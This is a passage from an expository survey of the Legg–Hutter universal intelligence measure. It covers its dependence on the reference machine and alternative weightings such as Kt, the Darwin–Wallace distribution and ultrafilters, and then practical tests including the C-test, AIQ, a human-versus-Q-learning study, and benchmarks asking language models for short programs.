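Complex environments may carry much of the weight and still have little effect on the ranking. In the environments that reward predicting n irregular bits, most strings have nearly the same complexity, so what an agent gains by guessing one string correctly it tends to lose on others. Hibbard adds that complex environments take longer to learn. If the discount is the same everywhere, even the best agents earn almost nothing from what they learn there. Other complex environments do separate agents. For example, adding a long, irregular sequence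 of pictures to the alternating game as scenery makes the program much longer, but an agent that ignores the pictures faces the same game as before. There is one such environment for every possible sequence of pictures, and all of them test the same simple ability. So simple tasks probably dominate the score, as Alexander feared, even where complex environments carry much of the weight.

### Equal weights and No Free Lunch

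Equal weights are the most obvious way to avoid favouring simple environments, but they are impossible for an infinite class and can make the measure useless for a finite one. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems, a result known as the No Free Lunch theorem. Some critics, including Edmonds, concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use.

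They conceded that a broader theorem of this kind might limit how high computable agents can score. Leike and Hutter later showed that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum discounted score, which rules out such a limit for that score.

Hibbard showed that equal weights can give every agent the same score in a finite version of the measure. His environments are *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. If all machines with the same number of states have the same weight, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2.

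The proof pairs up environments. Suppose an agent is about to take an action in some state, and the environment will give a reward of 0. The class also contains an environment that is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 at this point. The agent has never been in this state before, so its experience has been the same in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both. The two environments have equal weights, so rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely. This is true of every action at every step.

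The ban on repeated states is essential because, if a machine could return to a state, an agent could repeat an action that had earned a reward there and do better than one that ignored its experience. Hibbard defends the ban by citing the second law of thermodynamics, arguing that some irreversible process is always under way, so the universe never returns to exactly the same state. He concludes that a useful measure needs weights that let agents predict the future from the past. Weighting by program length is based on this idea.

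Seven years before Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors, Hibbard also proved that program length doesn't achieve this on every machine. For any environment μ, he builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs μ, while every other working program must begin with a long row of zeros. If the row has eleven zeros, the weight of every other environment is divided by 2,048, and together they weigh less than 0.001. Each agent's score is then within 0.001 of half its value in μ.

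Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a reference machine on which all agents have nearly the same score. His own proof didn't carry over to the Legg–Hutter score, which counts each behavior only once, because many finite-state machines behave identically. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior later achieved this result for agents with a finite lifetime. Legg and Hutter's reply is therefore correct about the theorem, but the theorem's conclusion can still hold under an unlucky choice of reference machine.

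Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with fixed memory, and setting a lower and an upper limit on program length. The lower limit stops a few tiny programs from dominating. The upper limit makes the class finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer, and complex environments can even count for more than simple ones. He would also use numbers for actions and observations. An agent can notice that 19.9 is close to 20, but with arbitrary symbols it can only tell whether two are the same. Using numbers also makes the environments more like the physical world, which science describes largely with numbers.

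He defends the restriction to finite environments with an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits. The restriction requires choices about the language, the limits and the weights for each size. The measure still depends on the reference machine, but an examiner who publishes these choices at least makes that dependence visible.

### Counting running time

A short program may need an enormous time to run, and few people would call such an environment simple. Leonid Levin's complexity measure *Kt* therefore adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

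$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\left\{\mathrm{length}(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p)\right\},$$

where p ranges over the programs that produce x. Compare a 20-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, with a 45-bit program that takes 1,000. Under K the first has about 33 million times the weight of the second. Under Kt their complexities are 60 and about 55, so the second has about 32 times the weight of the first. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* also gives slow programs less weight.

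Legg and Hutter suggest both as replacements for K in a practical test. Their main advantage is that they are computable. To check whether Kt(x) is at most 60, one only has to run programs of up to 60 bits for at most 2⁶⁰ steps each, which is a vast but finite search.

A drawback of Kt is that the invariance theorem becomes weaker. Legg and Hutter note that it holds only among machines that can simulate one another in linear time. If simulation squares the running time, a program of a million steps gains about 20 bits of complexity and one of a billion steps gains about 30, so no constant bounds the difference for all programs.

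Counting time also fails to exclude the worst reference machines. The environment that rewards only idleness runs very fast, so a reference machine can still give it most of the weight. Kt also counts the environment's running time, not the agent's, so the objection that the score ignores how long the agent takes to think still applies.

### Likeness to the actual world

Another approach is to give more weight to environments that agents are likely to meet. Ben Goertzel's *pragmatic general intelligence* measures an agent's expected success under a given distribution over environments and goals. The measure can fit any setting, but someone has to supply the distribution.

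Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to derive a weighting of environments from a general principle. They object that on most reference machines the universal distribution gives almost no weight to environments that contain other intelligent agents. They think using it to define intelligence might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children were similarly good at dealing with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others. A measure that copied human surroundings would include other agents, but it would be centred on humans and useless far above their level.

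Their alternative is the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It works as follows.

1. Draw an environment with a probability based on 2 to the power −K, and fill it with m agents drawn in the same way, using a second reference machine for the agents.
2. Let them interact. Each agent may die at each step, with a probability that falls as its average reward rises, and new agents replace the dead.
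3. Now and then, replace the environment with a newly drawn one but keep the agents.
4. After i steps, use the resulting probabilities of the agents to weight environments with agents in them.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the probability of dying at each step is δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is the agent's average reward so far. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages 1 has a 1% chance of dying, and an agent that averages −1 has an 11% chance. The scheme has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. Agents can't survive by specialising in one environment, because the environment keeps changing, but they always need to cope with other agents.

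Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, draw the replacements from the previous generation's distribution, so that successful kinds of agent become more common. They connect the proposal with the results of a prototype test built from random environments, which had given humans scores similar to those of fairly simple programs. One possible explanation was that the test lacked social tasks. Adding other agents would not be enough to make an environment social, because those agents might be unresponsive.

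The Darwin–Wallace distribution requires many choices, including two reference machines, the number of agents, the number of steps and the chances of death and replacement. The paper that proposes it acknowledges that it is incomputable, or intractable with a computable measure of complexity. The paper also notes that some universal machine would have roughly this distribution as its ordinary universal distribution, and that finding the machine would amount to defining the distribution. One can therefore regard the proposal as a way of choosing a reference machine.

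Selection may reduce the influence of the machine used for agents, since agents that earn little reward die out. But it can't correct the machine used for environments, because that machine determines what earns reward. If the machine used for environments gives most of its weight to those that reward idleness, idle agents survive and fill the later generations.

The weights can also be conditioned on a record of real observations. Each environment's initial weight of 2⁻ᴷ is multiplied by the probability that the environment gives to the record. If one environment has a complexity of 50 bits and gives the record a probability of 2⁻³⁰, and another has a complexity of 70 bits and gives it a probability of 2⁻⁵, the products are 2⁻⁸⁰ and 2⁻⁷⁵. The more complex environment then has 32 times the weight of the simpler one.

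This is the least arbitrary way to make the weights realistic, because it uses evidence instead of the model of evolution behind the Darwin–Wallace distribution. But the relative weights of environments that fit the record equally well still depend on the reference machine. The store of knowledge in Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland's theory has the same limitation.

### Environments as voters

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* drops numerical weights. Alexander treats deterministic environments as voters in an election between two deterministic agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the difference, or for a tie. He defends ignoring the size of the difference by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

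Someone then has to turn infinitely many votes into a result. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem states that with finitely many voters and at least three options, only a dictatorship can satisfy two reasonable conditions. The first is that the group prefers one option to another if every voter does. The second is that the group's choice between two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. With infinitely many voters, other methods exist, and Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that each corresponds to an *ultrafilter*. An ultrafilter is a list of the sets of voters that count as winning, with these rules:

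- The empty set is not winning.
- Adding voters to a winning set leaves it winning.
- The voters common to two winning sets also form a winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others is winning.

An ultrafilter is *free* if no single voter forms a winning set, so there is no dictator. The third rule makes the ranking consistent. If A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and these shared environments also form a winning set.

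The method completely removes the bias toward simple environments. No finite set is winning under a free ultrafilter, and there are only finitely many environments of up to 100 bits, or even up to a billion bits, so these have no influence on the result. If agent A beats agent B in the first billion environments on the list and loses in all the others, B ranks higher. This seems as hard to defend as the bias it replaces, since the first billion may be the only environments that anyone could ever run.

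Alexander chose this method because it lets him prove general theorems about intelligence. One theorem concerns a team of agents A and B, which acts like A if the first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. He proves that if A ranks above A′ and B above B′, the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. A weighted sum can violate this, for example when environments with even and odd first observations each have half the weight.

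| Agent | Value after an even start | Value after an odd start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| A′ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Team of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A and B are each better than their counterparts, but they form the worse team because each has to act in the half where it is weak.

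The ultrafilter avoids this result but introduces a serious defect. By the fourth rule, either the even-start environments or the odd-start ones are a winning set, and the other half has no effect on the ranking. Alexander proves that a team always ranks exactly level with one of its members, so an agent that uses each of two specialists where it does best ranks no higher than the better of the two. A measure of general intelligence should reward an agent for succeeding in a wider range of environments. Alexander acknowledges that his comparisons are "rather monolithic".

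The definition doesn't use program length, so it requires choosing an ultrafilter instead of a reference machine. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can write down a complete ranking of this kind. The ranking also depends on which ultrafilter is chosen. If two agents act differently in some environment, then the first does better in infinitely many environments and the second does better in infinitely many others. Every infinite set of environments is winning under some free ultrafilter, so either agent can rank higher. Alexander considers this dependence an advantage, since different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence.

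### Rewards and punishments

The middle of the scale is a more tractable problem. A random agent should score neither well nor badly, but with the usual weights its score depends on how the machine happens to treat environments that are generous to everyone. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, solve this by allowing rewards between −1 and 1, with totals in the same range. They give each environment μ a *dual*, written μ̄, in which every reward has the opposite sign. The dual of an agent, π̄, acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The expected total then also changes sign:

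$$V^{\bar{\pi}}_{\bar{\mu}} = -V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Subtracting 1 from every reward would also turn rewards into punishments, but changing the sign keeps every expected total between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1 would turn an environment that gives a reward of 1 once and 0 afterwards into one that gives 0 once and −1 forever after.

Next they modify the reference machine so that every program begins with either the keyword POS, which runs the program as usual, or NEG, which runs it with the sign of every reward reversed. Each environment now has exactly the same complexity as its dual, so the score of π̄ is minus the score of π. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score must be zero, just as mirror-image weights can give such an agent 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

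Some agents now have negative intelligence. A person who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know the right answers, and one could take the absolute value of the score to credit that knowledge. Alexander and Hutter consider both versions valid, the signed score as a measure of performance and the absolute value as a measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme. Anyone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine for which no program can work out the sign of every agent's score, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

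Symmetry rules out one of the embarrassing results about bad machines. An agent that never does anything ignores its rewards, so it scores zero on every symmetric machine and can't come close to the top score unless all agents score near zero. But the choice of machine can still determine which of the other agents score highest. For example, an environment might start with a reward of 0.01 and then give 0.9 if the agent's first action is 0, and −0.9 otherwise. Building Hibbard's biased machine for this environment and adding the two keywords gives the environment and its dual a weight of 1/4 each and leaves almost none for everything else.

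An agent that chooses action 0 after a positive first reward and action 1 after a negative one scores about 0.45, even if it learns nothing after that. An agent that makes the opposite choices scores about −0.45. The same method turns any reference machine into a symmetric one, so for every machine the condition excludes, it admits a closely related one.

Requiring further symmetries would exclude more machines. Alexander and Hutter show that a machine can also be built so that renaming the actions doesn't change the score. The example above would then fail, because a version with actions 0 and 1 exchanged would have the same weight. But adding symmetries can't make the choice of machine irrelevant, because Müller's second proof rules out weights that stay the same under every computable relabelling.

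Alexander and Hutter also suggest that one could welcome the remaining dependence on the choice of machine, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it no longer provides a single universal scale.

### Goals other than reward

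All of these proposals measure success by reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace reward with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible history. This number could be a sum of discounted rewards, or it might depend on what the agent observes, even if the agent receives no rewards. Their generalised AIXI maximises expected utility under the universal mixture, with the usual weights of 2 to the power −K.

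An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Without discounting, the one-time button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/k in cycle k violates this condition. If the agent never presses it, the utility is 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still press the button and get nearly 1. Discounted rewards satisfy the condition because rewards after a late enough step add very little to the utility.

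With general utilities, one must also decide how to interpret semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what happens next. They then use whichever way of filling in the missing probability gives the lowest expected utility.

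The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one example, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction and otherwise pays 2. The reward at step t has a weight of 2 to the power −t. If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the end means ignorance, the agent assumes it will then get the worst reward the environment can give, which is 1 per step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible future is then worth 0, the same as death.

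Wyeth and Hutter generalise the agent but do not propose a new score. Replacing expected reward with expected utility would give one, but it would judge all agents by a single goal, whereas the original score also sums over goals. To cover many goals, the new score would have to average over utility functions as well, and choosing their weights would raise the same problem as choosing weights for environments.

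## Estimating the score with actual tests

Scoring an agent exactly requires the complexity of every environment, which no program can compute, and the agent's value in infinitely many of them. Researchers have therefore built tests that use a limited number of tasks and rough measures of complexity. Of these tests, only the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient estimates a Legg–Hutter-style score. The others borrow ideas from the same theory but measure something else.

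### How far the score can be approximated

If a program can run the agent, one can approximate the agent's discounted score from below by running the programs for all environments in parallel, for longer and longer, and adding up the weighted rewards as they appear. The total never falls, and it converges to the score. But nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has produced nothing so far may still produce rewards later. If agent A leads agent B by 0.01 while the programs that have produced nothing have a combined weight of 0.05, B may still overtake A.

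*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) calls procedures like this *anytime algorithms*. Such an algorithm gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. The answer will be close to the right one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but how long that takes is unknown. A function with an anytime algorithm is *limit computable*. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for any theory of a perfect agent, since an ordinary computer can't even approach anything harder to compute.

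AIXI is provably not computable on any reference machine. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once it does anything else. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so it gets no reward, and by on-policy convergence the reward it expects approaches zero. But the environment predicts every percept correctly, so it keeps at least its initial weight of, say, one in a million, and AIXI always expects at least that much reward from departing. Eventually AIXI would expect less than this from its own policy and still follow it, which contradicts its definition.

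Part of the difficulty comes from ties. To choose an action, AIXI may have to establish that two actions have exactly the same value, and better and better approximations may never settle that. An agent that only has to stay within some ε of the best value can estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter show that this agent is limit computable. It is still not computable on some reference machines, and they construct one where this is so for ε = 1/9. Their abstract also states that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for an older definition of value, under which the agent plans as if the environment were certain never to end. Their results leave the question open for the definition they prefer.

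### Letter sequences graded by complexity

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's definition. A test-taker might be given the letters a, a, z, c, y, e, x and have to find the next one. The answer is g, because the sequence interleaves two simpler ones. The letters in odd positions go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x), and those in even positions go forwards two at a time (a, c, e, g).

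The test rates the complexity of each sequence with a variant of Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length. The programs run on a tiny machine with three registers, each holding one symbol, and an alphabet in which a follows z. A person's result is the sum of their performance on puzzles of increasing complexity.

Grading the puzzles requires a search through all shorter programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs. They also consider the C-test incomplete as a test of intelligence, because the person only predicts and never has to explore. Relatively simple programs can do well on ordinary IQ tests, and Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, infer that they would do well on C-tests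 too, which is another weakness of the C-test.

### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), avoids the search for shortest programs by generating programs from random bits. This method produces short programs more often by exactly the factor the theory requires, so nobody has to calculate the weights.

1. Generate a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Legg and Veness add a ninth, which writes a random value, so that environments can involve chance.
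2. Remove pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus. Discard the program if it never reads input or never writes output.
3. In each cycle, give the program the agent's latest actions and run it. The first symbol it writes is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation.
4. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in any cycle.
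5. Run it twice, once as it stands and once with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

The estimated score is the average reward over the N sampled programs:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where the last term is the reward that π actually earned with program $p_i$. Many programs may describe the same environment, and all of them count toward its weight, whereas the original formula counts only the shortest.

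About 90% of programs finish within the time limit. The rewards an agent would have earned on the rest are unknown and could change its score. If an agent averages 50 on the programs that finish, its average over all of them could be between 35 and 55. Raising the time limit had no measurable effect on the results, which suggests that the real error is smaller than this range allows.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs:

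- Random acts at random.
- Freq keeps the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. It usually takes the best action and occasionally a random one.
- Q(0) is a form of *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes each reward back to earlier steps that may have led to it.
- HLQ(λ) does the same but adjusts its own learning rate.
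- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI. It learns to predict its environment from recent history and simulates possible futures before it acts.

With 100,000 cycles per program, the scores rose in this order, as Legg and Veness had expected, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first because its more complex model takes longer to learn. In a separate experiment with 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated, but remembering more than about eight units of context did not seem to raise its score further.

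The number of cycles matters because AIQ does not discount rewards. The first 90 cycles determine nearly all of the score with a discount factor of 0.95, but less than 0.1% of it in a test of 100,000 equally weighted cycles. Legg and Veness dropped the discount because it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most. AIQ therefore rewards late learning, which barely affects the discounted Legg–Hutter score. When Legg and Veness tried discounting, the results resembled those of short runs, so MC-AIXI's first place depends on leaving rewards undiscounted.

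The sample also shows how much weight short programs get on one actual machine. Almost 40% of 200,000 usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, though a substantial share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of the programs with 30 symbols. To get more precision from the same number of runs, their software samples more heavily where rewards vary most and corrects for this in the average. For HLQ(λ), this sampling halved the share of the shortest programs.

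### Changing the machine and repeating the test

Adversarial reference machines can give almost any ranking, so Legg and Veness wanted to know how agents would rank on a fairly natural one. They changed the number of symbols each cell of the BF tape could hold from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, which also changed the number of actions and observations. They also swapped the order of reward and observation on the tape, and used more cells for the observation. The results stayed qualitatively the same, although the agents took longer to learn when there were more actions and observations.

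All of these are small changes to a single machine. Legg and Veness find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried, since that would be a lucky coincidence if sensible machines were rare. The result is fair evidence that a language designed without any agent in mind can rank agents sensibly, but it is weak evidence of how well the ranking would hold up in a very different language. Legg and Veness expect a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, to favour agents that are good with lists.

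They also expected AIXI to score well on any machine if agents could first train on samples from the test. This seems too optimistic, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would not experiment during training either.

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiments. His results for Freq and the three kinds of Q-learning corresponded well with the originals, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable but sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were small, which he thinks may mean that the environments are not complex enough. Agents with adjustable parameters need a long search for good values, and this search tunes them to the test.

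Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with VPG and PPO, two methods from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. VPG and PPO adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. All three methods reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely when training was short. Q-learning had the better start, and PPO learned faster than VPG. A single AIQ score is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the test. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

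### People against Q-learning

The AIQ test is impractical for people, who can't complete 100,000 cycles in each of 10,000 environments. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test for both people and machines that the examiner can stop at any time. It adapts to subjects of any ability and speed, and it samples simpler environments more often. It uses only environments that can distinguish between agents, which excludes any where an agent could lose all influence over its rewards. Because the test excludes these traps, it can't measure whether an agent avoids irreversible mistakes.

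Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 students and staff of a university department. Each environment was a set of cells connected by possible moves. Two agents called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards behind. The subject saw all the cells but did not know which agent was which. A subject who moved at random would average zero, and the best possible reward per step was 1.

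Each person played seven environments, which had three to nine cells and lasted 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves. Q-learning played the same environments. A pattern of average length repeated about seven to nine times in each, which gave players some time to discover and use it. The screen showed coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given people information that the program lacked.

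People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, with standard deviations of 0.150 and 0.122. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). A 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning, so neither can have been far ahead on this test.

The program benefited from tuning, as the researchers had chosen its two main parameters from 400 combinations by trying each in 1,000 sessions of similar environments. But people could carry over what they had learned from one environment to the next, while the program started afresh each time and had few moves to learn from. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), Q-learning had 10,000 steps in an environment with eight cells and slowly climbed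 to about 0.63. A program that moved to Good whenever Good was next to it got close to 0.5 there, and one that could foresee Good's next move got about 0.83.

Both people and Q-learning tended to earn less reward on more complex patterns. The researchers approximated a pattern's complexity by its length after compression with ordinary software, and this length had a correlation with reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. This supports the idea that tasks can be graded by program length without asking people which ones they find hard.

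Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they conclude that the test was not general enough to show the real difference between it and people. Legg and Veness likewise suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. A lack of social tasks is another possible explanation. All of these explanations rest on the assumption that a proper test would put people well ahead. Legg and Hutter had not been sure of that, because the human brain is so specialised.

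The experiment can't show which of these views is right because it doesn't estimate the Legg–Hutter score. Its environments were not generated from a general programming language, and each size from three to nine cells counted equally. The near-tie shows that a test can follow the theory's recommendations on complexity and reward and still fail to distinguish a person from a program based on a table of numbers.

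### Asking language models for short programs

Recent tests have returned to sequences, because a language model can write a program that reproduces one. The length of any program that prints a sequence is an upper limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and an examiner can check the program by running it. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is based on this idea.

One of their examples is a list of 74 numbers that take 8 bits each to store, or 592 bits in total. It contains a run of 22 numbers that increases by 3 each time, from 110 to 173. Storing these one by one takes 176 bits, but a single 24-bit instruction can generate them. With similar instructions for the other regular parts, the program for the whole list takes 320 bits. The standard compression program gzip, which looks for repeated pieces, can't shorten the list at all.

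In the main experiment, Yoran and colleagues gave two models 128-byte sequences from real data and shorter sequences generated by random programs, and asked for the shortest Python program that would print each one. In the table, a relative length above 1 means that the model's correct programs, even after compression with gzip, were longer on average than the gzipped data.

| Data | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: relative length | Llama-3.1-405B: correct programs |
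|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% |
| Audio, main features only | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% |
| Human DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% |
| Generated by random programs | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% |

On real data, more than 95% of the correct programs the researchers inspected only repeated the input in some form. A much smaller model, trained on a million pairs of programs and sequences, solved 92.5% of the generated sequences with programs little more than half as long as the gzip version, but it solved almost none of the real ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are from 2024, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

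A program's length also depends on its language and encoding. Yoran and colleagues attribute part of the poor compression to gzip, which is not designed for short Python programs. The trained model wrote in a special language with a more compact encoding. For a sequence of 1,024 bits, the constant in the invariance theorem can outweigh any regularity in the data.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, go further and present their test as a measure of progress toward superintelligence. They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is

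$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}.$$

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct and express a real rule, ρ₂ is the share that correctly list the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ is the share that just print the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers are simpler relative to the sequences.

| Model | Real rule | List of positions | Plain copy | Wrong | Score |
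|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The table in *SuperARC* also gives a score of 1.000 to AIXI and to the researchers' own method, which looks up short programs in a very large precomputed collection. The paper states that this result holds by design. The same method measures how simple the other answers are, so it is not an independent competitor. AIXI is incomputable, so it can't have taken the test.

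The scores are weak evidence for Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' conclusion that newer models have got worse at abstraction. A model that copies every sequence gets 0.008, while one that looks for a rule each time but always gets a digit wrong gets zero. The fall to zero may therefore reflect a change in how the models answer. The formula also gives at most a hundredth of the full mark for printing a sequence without any pattern, even though that is about the shortest program that produces it.

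When the researchers included sequences of whole numbers, the models scored much higher. The researchers attributed this to memorisation and based their main ranking on binary sequences. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also removes the tasks on which the models did best. Resampling the 100 binary sequences hardly changed the scores, so the result does not depend on a few of them. Resampling does not test the choice of machine, though, which matters most for short strings. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table.

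Both tests measure how well a model finds short descriptions of data, an ability AIXI also needs for prediction. They don't estimate the Legg–Hutter score, because the model takes no actions that affect what it sees next. A model could be excellent at finding short descriptions and still explore too little or take an action that permanently limits its reward.

### A scale without measurements

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and AIXI as points on one continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence. AGI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

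The report gives no score for any of these and states that its use of the measure is "not literal". It takes from the measure the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and has a theoretical maximum, so it does not need to set exact thresholds. It adds that a fair comparison with AIXI would judge a model's architecture and training method over the model's whole lifetime of learning. Comparing a trained model with AIXI would require giving AIXI the same training data first. By this standard, AIQ tests the right kind of thing because its agents start without knowledge and learn during the test, whereas the two tests of language models examine what training has already produced.

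*From AGI to ASI* also assumes that ASI would have a significantly higher Legg–Hutter score than AGI. Its definitions do not guarantee this, because they refer to tasks of human interest, while the score covers all computable environments and gives most of them weights that have nothing to do with people. A system could surpass every human organisation at human tasks and still gain little in score under a given reference machine. The paper mentions two remedies: restricting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, or choosing a reference machine that favours such tasks. Either would bring the score closer to the paper's definitions, but someone would have to decide which tasks count.
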